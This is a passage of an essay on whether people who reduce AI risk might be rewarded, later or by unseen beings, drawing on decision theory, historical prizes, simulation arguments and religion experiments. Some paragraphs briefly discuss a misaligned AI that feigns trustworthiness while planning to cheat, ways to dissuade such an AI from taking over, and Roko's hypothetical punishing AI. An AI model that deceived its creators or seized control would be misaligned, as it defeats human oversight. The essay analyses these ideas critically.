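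If the lie detector is equally accurate for honest and dishonest travellers, the average losses are:

- Traveller who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1 million = $10,990.
- Traveller who would refuse: 0.99 × $1 million = $990,000.

Paying is still the better rule with a much less perceptive driver, as long as the driver's predictions are more than 50.025% accurate.

Policy-based decision theories evaluate the general rule for deciding, including how it affects anyone who predicts it. In functional decision theory, the traveller treats the choice of whether to pay as the output of a way of reasoning that the driver's prediction also depends on. A traveller who imagines refusing must therefore also imagine being left in the desert, so the traveller pays, even when already safe in the city.

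One argument for these theories starts from the fact that a causal decision theorist in the desert would gladly sign a binding contract to pay. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that if it makes sense to bind oneself, it also makes sense to act as though one had, without needing a contract. Some causal decision theorists instead think it is rational both to sign the contract beforehand and to keep the money if there was no contract to sign.

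Most people feel that the traveller should pay, but their reasons may have little to do with decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* compares the hitchhiker with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and a skilled predictor has put $1 million in the other only if she expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind. The player can see that both boxes are full. Leaving the $1,000 is equivalent to paying the driver, yet the most common view is that the player should take both boxes. People may judge the two cases differently because refusing to pay the driver betrays someone who saved your life. If so, the popularity of paying the driver is better evidence that people value gratitude than that they accept policy-based theories.

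#### The payer as the hitchhiker

In the AI case, the future payer is in the traveller's position and today's potential helpers are in the driver's. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of survival if nobody expects a reward, and that the payer values resources in proportion to their amount. A payer who follows a rule of giving helpers 1% of everything keeps 99% if humanity survives. Because 99% of 50.5% is almost exactly 50%, the rule breaks even if the prospect of payment raises the chance of survival by about 0.5 percentage points, or 5,000 microdooms.

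A payer following a policy-based theory could thus have a strong reason to pay, but only if the prospect of payment changes what people do.

### Whether a future payer can influence people today

A policy can matter even if others can only predict it imperfectly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give the example of programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their AI will cooperate with them. Those programmers know their AI in detail, but nobody can inspect an AI or a civilisation that doesn't exist yet.

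Suppose a researcher guesses that the eventual payer is 50% likely to reward her, and decides that is enough to justify helping. She would have made the same guess whether the payer was generous or mean, so a mean payer gets her help and keeps the money. Her belief is enough to motivate her, but the payer has a reason to pay only if she would be at least slightly more likely to help when the payer was in fact going to reward her.

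People's guesses about whether they will be repaid might be linked, if only very weakly, to the payer's choice. Researchers today can ask what a wise agent would do, and a future AI may consider the same arguments. If there is a convincing case against paying, some researchers might find it and stop counting on the reward. Even a weak link can justify offering a small reward. Offering a billionth of all resources breaks even when it raises the chance of survival by half a billionth.

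However, an extremely capable payer could examine the evidence and become very confident that a given helper hadn't been able to tell payers from refusers. Similar arguments arise about whether a misaligned AI would leave humanity a single star system, perhaps 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable resources. To justify refusing, the AI might need its chance of being wrong to be as small as the chance of a fair coin landing heads about 80 times in a row. Such confidence may be possible with enough records of what people believed and why.

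The link is more plausible if the transition comes soon, because many of the people who would give the rewards are already alive. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares predicting another agent's decisions to judging its reputation. People can look at how the leaders of an AI company have treated former staff, or whether a government has paid its debts. But this evidence may be a poor guide to how they would behave with far more power.

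#### People who would have helped anyway

If future people or an aligned AI repaid people only to influence past behavior, they would have no reason to reward a salaried researcher or an altruist who would have done the same work anyway. They would reward only those who helped because they expected a reward. Many of today's alignment researchers would therefore get nothing.

If the payer can't tell these groups apart, it can still afford to reward everyone. If humanity has a 50% chance of survival, averting one more microdoom raises the payer's expected resources by a millionth of the total. Paying the benchmark of 10⁻⁸ only if humanity survives has an expected cost of half that amount. The payer therefore breaks even if the reward caused just one in 200 of the averted microdooms it pays for.

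A payer with good enough records could save money by excluding the other 199. But if people expected that, they would have a reason to become less generous, or to announce that they were working only for the reward. The payer can avoid this problem by paying everyone who helped. That rule is also easier for people today to predict, since they don't have to guess how an AI will judge their motives.

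#### A calculation nobody can do

Policy-based theories also lack a method for working out how much influence a payer has. In functional decision theory, the payer must ask what researchers in 2026 would have done if its own decision procedure had produced a different answer. But a fixed procedure given the same information can produce only one answer, just as 2 + 2 can equal only 4, so the payer has to reason about something logically impossible. *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that the theory's main drawback is the lack of a satisfactory account of how to do this. Soares and Fallenstein likewise write that a satisfactory theory of reasoning about choices not taken "does not yet exist".

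*Functional Decision Theory* treats the gap as a technical one because people seem to manage without a complete theory, by noticing when someone is predicting them and adjusting. That works well enough for the hitchhiker, since the driver is present and the two possible outcomes are obvious. But people who accept the same theories disagree about whether a human today can trade with a future superintelligence at all, so the approach doesn't work well here.

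The optimist who gave the 70% estimate is confident that wiser people will reject any theory in which later rewards can't influence earlier acts, much as educated people now accept evolution. A critic pointed out that even then, the right theory, applied correctly, might show that rewarding people from before the transition creates almost no incentive, which could leave helpers with nothing. This objection seems hard to answer while nobody can calculate how large the incentive is. It also means the case for a large reward can't rest on decision theory alone.

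#### What these theories do not promise

Supporters of policy-based theories have themselves argued against the assumption that agents who follow these theories will be kind to one another. These agents cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent of this kind would cooperate with a copy of itself, because the copy will make the same choice. It would normally betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock can't respond. Humans are in the same position as the rock if they would release an AI, or help to build one, regardless of what it was going to do.

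An AI whose goals had nothing to do with human welfare would repay humans only if doing so served its goals. In principle, people could refuse to release it until they had checked that it would keep a bargain, but anyone who understood an AI well enough to check this could probably build one that helped people without any bargain. An AI with the wrong goals would also have a strong incentive to look trustworthy while planning to cheat.

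Rewards would therefore probably come from people, or from AI systems that share human concerns. They might not need a theory of acausal trade to reward those who helped.

### Gratitude and fairness

Many people tip in restaurants they will never visit again and would feel mean if they didn't. Future people might reward alignment researchers in the same spirit, and some people alive today already say they would. Such a reward doesn't need to influence the past, because a grateful giver doesn't ask whether it caused the help. Grateful people would also first reward the altruists whom someone acting purely strategically would leave out. But the reward can reduce free riding only if potential helpers expect it.

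Small gifts from a small share of people could add up to a large reward for each helper. Suppose only 1% of 8 billion people give anything, and each of those 80 million gives a thousandth of their wealth. If everyone is equally wealthy, the gifts total 80,000 times one person's wealth. Split among 10,000 helpers, that is eight times one person's wealth each. With a million helpers, each would get 8% of one person's wealth, so the reward is best for early helpers in a small field.

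The example avoids the second-order free-rider problem by assuming that some people give anyway, as donors do today. A single government or AI that controlled all resources could also avoid it by paying on everyone's behalf, but then one decision would determine whether anyone was repaid.

Fairness is a less reliable motive because it supports competing claims. A researcher who gave up $355,000 a year to do independent alignment work seems to deserve at least that much back. But people born later could complain that they never had a chance to help, and people harmed during the transition might have a stronger claim than those who made it safer. Some argue that a person who didn't know whether they would be born early or late would never agree to give everything to the early people. Others see no reason to decide from behind this veil of ignorance. Modest compensation could still be fair despite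 these disputes, but a reward of 80 average fortunes is harder to justify.

The bonuses that employers often give for past work are weaker evidence of gratitude than they seem, because employers usually give them to staff they hope to keep and with their reputation in mind. When an old project turns out well, few employers send money to people who worked on it but left years ago.

### What past societies paid

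The British Parliament's grants to Edward Jenner are an encouraging case. Jenner carried out his first smallpox vaccination in 1796 and published his method instead of keeping it secret. Parliament had promised him nothing, but it granted him £10,000 in 1802 and another £20,000 in 1807. This was a large sum for a country doctor, but small compared with the good he did. If vaccination had saved only 10,000 lives, the grants would have come to £3 a life. But Benjamin Jesty, a farmer who had used cowpox to protect his family 22 years before Jenner's first vaccination, received no grant from Parliament.

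Rewards for preventing a catastrophe have been smaller and have come later. In October 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine near Cuba. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gave his family its $50,000 Future of Life Award in 2017, nineteen years after his death. To someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, $50,000 paid in 55 years is worth about $3,400 today.

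Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of an American missile attack was false, was rewarded somewhat better. He won the €25,000 Dresden Peace Prize in 2013, and his family received the Future of Life Award in 2018, the year after he died. Neither man could have expected such a prize, so their cases are evidence about how grateful people are, but not about whether the prospect of gratitude changes what anyone does.

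Prevention may be rewarded so little partly because people don't see the disasters it averts. A future AI might be able to solve this problem by estimating how close humanity came to disaster. But most societies also reward past heroes to encourage new ones. Parliament, for example, had good reason to want more inventors like Jenner. A civilisation that had permanently aligned its AI might never need another alignment researcher, so it would have less to gain from showing that such work is rewarded.

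The American War of Independence offers a closer parallel to a reward that depends on survival. In 1780 the Continental Congress promised half pay for life to officers who served until the end of the war, which would be worth nothing if the British won. The Americans won, but in 1783 Congress replaced the promise with five years' full pay, in certificates that soon lost much of their value. Many officers sold theirs cheaply. The United States honoured the debt only in 1828, 45 years later, when it was much richer and granted full pay for life to the officers who were still alive.

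These cases are a biased sample, because people who received something are easier to find than people who were forgotten. Even so, Parliament, the United States and the prize-givers were all able to reward old services, and all paid far less than the services were worth. A much richer future society could do the same. But if it had so much that generosity cost it almost nothing, it might pay helpers more than any past society could have afforded.

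### Making a promise binding today

A public promise would help with several of these problems. People could read its terms instead of guessing what a superintelligence will decide, and honesty would be a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on settling any question in decision theory. An AI company might promise a share of its future profits to people who reduced the risk, including outsiders and employees of its rivals. The promise would be worth most if the company succeeded and property rights survived.

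The company could also write the promise into the instructions that define how its AI should behave. This might bind the AI more firmly than a contract binds a company, but only if the company can't rewrite the instructions later and developers have solved enough of the alignment problem for the AI to follow them. A government could put the promise into law, but a later government could repeal it.

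A donor could offer more security by giving money to an independent trust. Alfred Nobel's 1895 will left most of his fortune to fund prizes, and the resulting foundation still awards them. A similar trust could hold $1 billion in AI company shares and later divide them among people whom a panel judged to have reduced the risk. With 10,000 recipients, each would get $100,000 at today's value, or $10 million if the shares rose a hundredfold. People who expected an award could sell part of it in advance, as with impact certificates, and the price would reflect how much investors trusted the promise.

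Another option is to remove a penalty instead of promising a reward. In the discussion of *How to hopefully ethically make money off of AGI*, one participant considered a fund to buy safety researchers' shares in their companies. A researcher who owns millions of dollars' worth of shares may hesitate to report a danger or call for a halt, since either could wipe out most of their savings. The fund would pay them before the outcome was known, so they wouldn't have to predict whether anyone would repay them later.

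These arrangements are more credible because somebody pays for them now, whereas a promise to hand out galaxies costs nothing today and nobody can yet enforce it. But a donor who could put $1 billion into a trust has the same reason as everyone else to leave the expense to others.

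## Whether simulators, other civilisations or a god might reward helpers

A trust needs a donor today, and future people can pay only if humanity survives. An existing payer far richer than we are would have neither limitation. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a possible payer of this kind, which he calls the "cosmic host". The host is whatever being or group of beings has the most influence over the cosmos. It could include advanced civilisations, superintelligent AI systems, a god, or whoever is running a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several separate ways one could exist, for example if the universe is infinite or if there are many universes.

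Bostrom concludes that we have moral and selfish reasons to build AI that respects the host's norms. He doesn't promise individuals a reward, but others have suggested that such beings might give them one.

### Five steps to a reward

A person who helps with alignment can expect a reward of this kind only if all of the following are true:

1. A powerful being beyond our view exists.
2. It notices what individuals do, including small contributions.
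3. It wants alignment to succeed.
4. It is able to reward a person here.
5. It does so.

Suppose someone gives each of the five steps a 30% chance, assuming the earlier steps are true. The chance of a reward is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. At those odds, someone who gives up $100,000 to avert one microdoom would need a reward of about $41 million to break even on average.

| Chance given to each step | Chance of a reward | Reward needed |
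|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | $3.2 million |
| 30% | 0.24% | $41 million |
| 10% | 0.001% | $10 billion |
| 5% | 0.00003% | $320 billion |

Halving every probability makes the necessary reward 32 times as large, but people can imagine a reward of any size. A 0.24% chance of $1 billion is worth $2.4 million on average, which is 24 times the cost. Even if each step had only a 5% chance, a reward of $1 trillion would be worth three times the cost on average.

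The 30% figures are only an illustration, and different possible rewarders would fail at different steps. Someone running a simulation could probably see everything we do and reward us easily, while a civilisation in another galaxy could do neither. Bostrom adds that simulators may have to avoid interfering, and that a host may care much more about what a later, more powerful humanity does than about what anyone does today.

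The form of the reward also matters. Someone who values every doubling of their wealth equally might do the work for one guaranteed doubling. At a 0.24% chance of being rewarded, they would need an offer of more than 400 doublings, which no economy could supply. But someone who would do the work for one guaranteed extra year of good life would need an offer of only about 410 extra years at the same chance, if they value later years as much as earlier ones. A simulator or a god might be able to offer that.

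### Tiny chances of vast rewards

In 2009 Bostrom published a version of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. The man is almost sure the stranger is lying, but however small a chance he gives the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Anyone who judges bets only by their average payoff seems bound to give in, and the same reasoning would lead them to choose a career for the sake of a huge reward from an imaginary benefactor.

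One way to avoid this problem is to become more doubtful as the promised reward grows. If a reward of $1 billion is at most a thousandth as likely as a reward of $1 million, the larger promise adds nothing to the incentive. Another is to ignore chances below some limit, though any limit is arbitrary. A chance of 0.24% is not especially small, since people insure their homes against less likely events. The objection is much stronger if a fair estimate of the probability of each step is 5% or lower.

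A rule against acting on tiny chances need not forbid averting a single microdoom, because 100,000 people who each avert one lower the risk by ten percentage points between them. But if they are all working for a reward from the same unseen benefactor, either the benefactor exists and can reward all of them or none of them gets anything, so adding people doesn't make a reward more likely.

Infinite rewards create a further problem. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence because they stake something finite for a chance of infinite happiness. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers describe an objection from the philosophers Duff and Hájek that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has infinite expected value. Tying your shoes has some tiny chance of leading you to believe in God, so it is worth as much as believing. Similarly,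 an infinite reward for alignment work would give someone no more reason to do the work than to toss a coin and do it only on heads.

Jackson and Rogers reply that people can sensibly compare infinite rewards. Anyone choosing between two equally happy eternities should prefer one with a 99.9999% chance of arriving to one with a 0.0001% chance. They suggest treating heaven as a finite amount of happiness per moment that lasts for ever, and comparing these amounts weighted by their probabilities. This works only if a person can feel a limited amount of happiness at once. Otherwise, as they acknowledge, a "super-worldview" could promise so much pleasure that it would win even if hardly anyone believed it.

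### Rewards from simulators

In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom claims that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost never become able to simulate conscious people, civilisations with that ability almost never use it, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If every real civilisation ran 1,000 simulations of its own past, only one in 1,001 civilisations that looked like ours would be real.

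*How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), by the economist Robin Hanson, works out how a person should act if they might be living in a simulation. The possibility matters even to someone who isn't sure of it, because a sensible decision considers all the worlds they might be in, weighted by how likely each one is. Hanson imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, which someone in the future has paid to attend. It lasts one night and includes only the people in the building. A simulated guest has no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the guest will never retire and the simulation doesn't include Ethiopia.

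Hanson concludes that people who might be in a simulation should, other things being equal, care less about others and live more for today. This could weaken the motive for alignment work, but not by much unless they are nearly certain they are in one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance they live in a simulation where only one person in a hundred is conscious. The value of averting a microdoom for 340 million Americans then falls from $3.4 billion to about $2.7 billion. If they were certain, the value would still be $34 million, or 340 times the cost, provided the simulation continued.

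Hanson also suggests how a simulated person might earn a reward. Simulators may keep people who entertain them, so it could help to be funny, heroic or outrageous, to take part in pivotal events, and to keep famous people happy. If the simulators enjoy playing "a moral God", rewarding and punishing people for how they lived, it would help to lead a life they consider praiseworthy. That would require guessing what morality appeals to people who like playing God, which Hanson jokes is unlikely to emphasise humility much.

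This advice only partly supports alignment work. Hanson thinks simulators may prefer worlds that resemble their own history, which ended in wealth and power, so a world heading for extinction might interest them less. Alignment research is also a good way to be near a pivotal event. But a success that nobody noticed would not entertain simulators much. Hanson also warns that a simulation might stop soon after its most interesting event, which gives a selfish person a reason to prolong the danger.

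#### An afterlife for simulated people

*The simulation hypothesis and the heaven clause* describes a more generous arrangement. In it, armies and investment funds simulate whole societies to forecast wars and markets, and switch them off once they have the data. Activists persuade the companies to give the simulated people a happy afterlife. Doing so would be evidence that our own simulators, if they resemble us, had done the same.

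An afterlife for everybody would not reduce free riding, because people who had done nothing would get it too. A civilisation would have to reserve it, or some extra part of it, for those who helped. Our descendants could adopt such a rule, and people who expected them to might become more hopeful that their own simulators had done the same. But the simulators would have to keep supplying computing power after they had got what they wanted from the simulation.

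#### A simulator with no interest in us

In *Our Reality* (2025), the economist James Miller and a co-author propose that the simulator could be a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that pursues a goal, such as turning everything it can reach into paperclips, with no regard for people. As it spreads through space, it may try to predict what rival AIs it will meet by simulating many species like ours and recording what kind of superintelligence each one builds.

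Such a simulator would watch AI researchers closely, since their decisions produce the data, and it could reward them however it liked. But it would have no preference between an aligned AI and a dangerous one, because it only wants an accurate sample. Miller and his co-author see the amount of suffering in the world as evidence for this view, because simulators with human morals would be less likely to allow it. If they are right, the existence of simulators gives little reason to expect a reward.

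They predict that the simulation will end or restart once humans either lose control to a superintelligence or ensure they never build one, and that it might end once only one kind of AI is possible. One reader newly feared that the simulator would switch everyone off even if alignment succeeded. Another suggested pausing AI development, since the simulator would have to wait for the result. The extra time would benefit everyone in the simulation, including people who had opposed the pause, so it would be another public good rather than a reward for helpers.

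Readers also doubted the premise. One argued that an AI could use simulations that need much less computation, perhaps with nobody conscious in them, to learn roughly what humans would build. Another pointed out that a simulation is most useful if it works like the real world, in which case people should act the same way whether or not they are in one.

### Messages to other civilisations

Miller and avturchin (2025) also consider rewards from outside any simulation. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, they propose using radio telescopes to warn other civilisations not to run any code that arrives from Earth, because a misaligned AI might spread by sending copies of itself as signals. The warning would give the AI less to gain from a takeover, and might lead any aliens already watching us to treat us better.

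The reward in the proposal would go to AI systems. In the message, humanity would ask aliens to favour any AI that had treated its creators well, and promise to do the same. An AI that expected to meet other civilisations would then have a reason to keep humans alive. Nothing in the message would help aliens find or reward the people who had worked on alignment. If aliens did treat humanity better, everyone would benefit, so each person could leave others to pay for the transmitter.

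Distance is also a problem. The post recommends aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, because civilisations there would have the most time to prepare. A ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light would reach them about 280,000 years after the warning arrived. But a reply would not reach Earth for at least five million years. One reader put the chance of helping any aliens at nearly zero. The response was that the benefit would be enormous and the cost tiny, the same reasoning that makes Pascal's mugging hard to resist. Another reader feared that the signal would invite an attack.

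Two other proposals also aim to influence the AI's behaviour. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests that a civilisation with an aligned AI should run many simulations of societies about to build superintelligence. A misaligned AI would then have a reason to spare its creators, in case it was in a simulation. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humanity promise to act against any AI that doesn't share its creators' values. If either plan worked, failing at alignment would be less deadly, so people would have slightly less reason to prevent that failure.

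### Roko's proposal of punishment

In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), the LessWrong user Roko argued that markets pay people for producing what others want, but that nothing similar rewards someone who gives to a very effective charity. Billions of people each gain too little to notice, while the giver's partner, children and friends notice the time and money they lose. They may think the giver strange or withdraw their affection. Roko called this the altruist's burden.

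His evidence was mostly personal, and readers questioned it. One replied that families resent anything that takes away attention, charitable or not, and that people can choose friends who approve. Where the burden exists, it raises the reward needed. If someone gives up $100,000 and would pay another $20,000 to avoid the strain on their marriage, an outside payer has to offer $120,000.

In July 2010 Roko suggested that a future aligned AI might punish people who had known about existential risk but had not given all their spare income to reducing it, because the expectation of punishment would have made them give more. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because only people who had heard of the threat were supposed to be in danger. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko was arguing against building such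 an AI, not asking for donations, and that other LessWrong users promptly rejected his argument.

There are good reasons to doubt that a future AI would punish people for giving too little. Once the AI exists, punishing people for past choices would use resources and change nothing. The AI would do best if people believed the threat but it never carried it out. A policy-based decision theory might recommend carrying out a threat, but only if the victims could predict the AI in detail and would give in to the threat. Nobody today can predict a future AI that well, and people who ignore such threats remove the reason for making them. An AI that tortured people for giving too little would also violate the human values it was supposed to share.

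The threat would have been a bad incentive even if people had believed it. Anyone who had never heard of existential risk would be safe, so people would have a reason not to learn about it. One critic predicted that the threat would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute that was trying to build the AI, rather than more donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the mob's side.

Rewards would also use resources and depend on difficult predictions, which counts against them, as it does when future people decide whether to repay their helpers. But the reason people have to ignore threats doesn't apply to offers, and a kind AI could reward someone without betraying its own values. One reader joked that Roko had been "ripped off" and should have demanded a vast reward for a small, half-hearted effort.

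### Payers who reward the opposite

Pascal considered only one god. The many-gods objection is that other gods may reward different conduct. Jackson and Rogers give the example of someone who thinks that either Christianity or Islam might be true, and that each would send followers of the other to hell. Both choices then offer a chance of infinite happiness and a chance of infinite misery, so we can't use ordinary arithmetic to tell which is better. Atheism raises the same problem, since some unknown law of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention the philosopher Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who bet on him and rewards those who don't.

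Simulators, other civilisations or a god might also disagree about alignment. A simulator who enjoys disasters might reward people for letting one happen. A god might regard the creation of artificial minds as arrogant. Bostrom suggests that a cosmic host might object to AI that serves only humans, much as people object to a selfish person.

Let *p* be the chance that helping earns a reward, *q* the chance that staying out earns an equal one, and R its size. Helping is worth its cost c only if (p − q)R ≥ c. With p at 0.243% and c at $100,000, the results are:

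| Chance that staying out earns the reward | Reward needed to make helping worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | $41 million |
| 0.1% | $70 million |
| 0.2% | $233 million |
| 0.24% | $3.3 billion |
| 0.243% or more | No reward is enough |

An outside party that rewards everybody doesn't change the choice between helping and staying out, because it adds the same amount to both. One that rewards only people who speed up dangerous AI doesn't make staying out more attractive, but it does give a selfish person a reason to do harm. Harmful work may then look better than helping if it also comes with a good salary.

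1000-Word Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2021) gives the usual reply, that "probability matters". A 90% chance of an infinite good is better than a 10% chance of the same good, so people should bet on the religion they think most likely to be true. Rival rewarders would therefore cancel the incentive only if they were about as likely to reward people as those who favour alignment, or if they offered larger rewards.

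There is some reason to think that those who might reward helpers are more likely to favour alignment than to oppose it. Beings who reward strangers probably care about others, and so would probably prefer us to survive. Miller's simulator rewards nobody, so it does not offset any reward for alignment work. An advanced civilisation might also have reason to reward work on AI that would respect other civilisations if it left Earth, but such AI may differ from AI that does what its developers intend. Some civilisations might prefer that we build no advanced AI at all.

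These considerations may be enough to make *p* a little larger than *q*, but the argument for vast rewards needs a much more precise estimate of the difference. If the reward is $1 trillion, a difference of one in ten million between the two chances is worth $100,000, so whether to spend years on alignment would depend on a difference far too small for anyone to judge. If the true difference were equally small in the other direction, a selfish person would have an equally strong reason to stay out. A larger reward would increase the loss from getting the direction wrong without making the direction easier to judge.

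### Contributing as evidence that others contribute

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a reason to help that doesn't depend on anyone rewarding the helpers. It starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer without talking to one another. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting.

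The letter also says that the organiser chose players who think alike about such problems. A player who decides to cooperate then has evidence that the other 19 will too. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality. Cooperating costs the player $5, and the others can provide at most $38, so cooperating is the better choice if it raises the player's estimate of each other player's chance of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million players instead of 20, an increase of 0.00025 percentage points would be enough.

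The same reasoning could apply to alignment researchers. In the earlier example, 500,000 people could each avert one microdoom for $100,000. A selfish person among them breaks even if deciding to help is evidence that about 10,000 people in total will help. For that, the decision must raise their estimate of everyone else's chance of helping by about two percentage points. Someone who follows causal decision theory would ignore this evidence, because the decision doesn't cause anyone else to help.

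Oesterheld thinks this kind of reasoning matters little among people on Earth, because they have better evidence about one another. A potential researcher can look up how many people work on alignment, for example. But if the universe is very large, or there are many universes, there are probably many beings who think like us and about whom we know almost nothing else. Our own choices may then be some of the best evidence we have about theirs.

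This evidence is useless to a purely selfish person, because researchers on a distant planet can't lower the risk on Earth or send anyone a reward. But it can matter a great deal to someone who cares even slightly about strangers everywhere. Suppose the decision to help is also evidence that 1,000 similar people will each avert a microdoom in a civilisation as large as the United States. The good involved is then about 1,000 times as great, but the person still gives up only $100,000. They would need to care about each stranger only 1/34 million as much as about themselves, instead of the 1/34,000 needed when only Americans count.

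When choices are correlated, the beings elsewhere don't have to observe the helper, remember what the helper did or keep a promise. They also don't have to predict the helper's choice, as each side must in acausal trade. Oesterheld argues that the two sides don't even have to be able to help each other. Someone may have reason to help beings who can do nothing in return, because choosing to help is evidence that other beings, whom that person can't help, will be equally generous to them.

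Cooperating in this way also affects what a person should work on. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. They can add one unit to what they value, or 100 units to what others elsewhere value, such as art, science and happy lives. Choosing the second option is evidence that distant beings with other priorities will reduce suffering where they can easily do so. An alignment researcher who accepted this argument would have reason to work on AI that takes many values into account, and on making sure that future AI systems reason well about this kind of cooperation.

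## Whether belief in an unseen watcher changes what people give

An unseen reward can change what people do only if they believe it may come. The best evidence on such beliefs comes from studies of religion. Billions of people think a god watches them and will reward or punish them, and researchers have tested whether this belief makes them treat strangers better when no human is looking. Other experiments test whether a picture of eyes has a similar effect.

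### Reminding people of God

Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player gives nothing. Shariff and Norenzayan (2007), in *God Is Watching You*, gave each player ten $1 coins. Half of the 50 players in their first experiment had just unscrambled ten sentences, five of which contained a religious word. Psychologists call this priming, because it is supposed to bring an idea to mind without people noticing. The players who saw the religious words gave $4.22 on average, and the others gave $1.84. In a second experiment, players who saw religious words also gave more than players who unscrambled neutral sentences.

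FORRT's *God Is Watching You*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, both of which failed. One used Japanese students. The other, by Gomes and McCullough, had 650 participants. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018) reports that they gave $4.28 after religious words and $4.49 after neutral ones. Shariff and Norenzayan replied that people who already give almost half have little room to become more generous. In earlier experiments, players who saw no religious words had given only 14–33%.

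Billingsley and colleagues ran two experiments that addressed this objection. They recruited 1,909 Americans online, where nobody could identify them, and in the second experiment players could take money from the stranger as well as give it. The scrambled sentences from 2007 had no effect in either experiment. Other participants spent five minutes writing about God and their religion, which raised giving slightly, but only among religious people. An essay about faith is a much more obvious reminder, and some writers may have guessed what the experiments were testing. The researchers excluded anyone who said so.

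Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, reach different conclusions. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, and the result of a meta-analysis depends on how statisticians correct for that bias. Billingsley and colleagues report an analysis of all kinds of helpful behaviour by Shariff and others, and an analysis of only dictator games by Gomes and McCullough.

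| Analysis | Experiments | Effect of religious priming (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful behaviour | 25 | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Helpful behaviour, corrected | 25 | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.32 |
| Dictator games | 6 | 0.37 | −0.09 to 0.83 |
| Dictator games, corrected | 6 | −0.12 | −0.45 to 0.21 |

Another group applied two corrections to the larger dataset and found a small effect with one and no effect clearly different from zero with the other.

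Even if the effect is real, it might not come from belief in a watcher. In Shariff and Norenzayan's second experiment, words such as "jury" and "court" raised giving about as much as religious words did. *Religion and Morality* discusses the possibility that people associate all these words with good behaviour. On the other hand, if unscrambling sentences with religious words doesn't raise giving, that doesn't show that belief has no effect, because someone who constantly believes God is watching may not need a reminder.

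### Cheating in private

A better test measures what people believe and then how they behave. Purzycki and colleagues (2016) did this with 591 people in eight societies. Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, extended the work to 2,228 people, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius and Buddhists in Siberia.

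The main game hides each player's choices. The player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. In one round, one cup belongs to the player and the other to an unnamed person in a distant village who shares the player's religion. In another round, the first cup belongs instead to a fellow believer from the player's own community. For each coin, the player silently picks a cup and rolls the die. One colour means the coin should go into the chosen cup, and the other means it should go into the opposite cup. The researchers later pay out whatever each cup contains.

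Nobody can catch an individual cheat, because only the player knows which cup they had in mind and how the die fell. But a fair die sends half the coins to each cup on average, so honest players should average about 15 coins in the stranger's cup. A player who puts in only 10 may have done so by chance, since about one honest player in 20 would put in 10 or fewer. If 100 players average 13, chance is no longer a believable explanation, and the researchers can conclude that some of them cheated.

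Lang and colleagues asked each player four yes-or-no questions about whether a locally important god monitors people and punishes them. Players who answered yes to all four had 26% higher odds of putting a coin in the distant stranger's cup instead of their own than players who answered no to all four. With that increase, a player who would otherwise have put 13.5 coins in the stranger's cup would put in about 15.2. The odds were 22% higher when the other cup belonged to someone in the player's community. In a dictator game with 10 coins, belief in a watchful, punishing god was associated with giving the distant stranger up to 1.25 coins more.

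This is much stronger evidence than the 2007 experiments. The sample was large and varied, the choices were private, and Lang and colleagues published their predictions before analysing the data. They also compared people within the same society and allowed for age, household size and poverty. But the result is still a correlation, and people who are honest for other reasons may find a strict god easier to believe in. At some sites, Lang and colleagues tried to settle this by reminding a random group of players of their god, for example by holding the game in a temple. These players gave distant fellow believers no more than players without a reminder did. Lang and colleagues think this is because players without a reminder were already close to an equal split.

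*Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) used the same data to look for the reason behind the correlation. The players had listed, in their own words, what angers their god. If people give more because they fear punishment for selfishness, players who listed moral offences should have given more than those who listed other offences, such as neglecting rituals. Overall they didn't, even when the analysis counted only offences related to sharing and exchange. Belief in a god who knows a lot and punishes people was still associated with slightly fairer play. These results make it less likely that believers were working out how their god would respond to their choices in the game, which is how an unseen reward for alignment work is supposed to motivate people.

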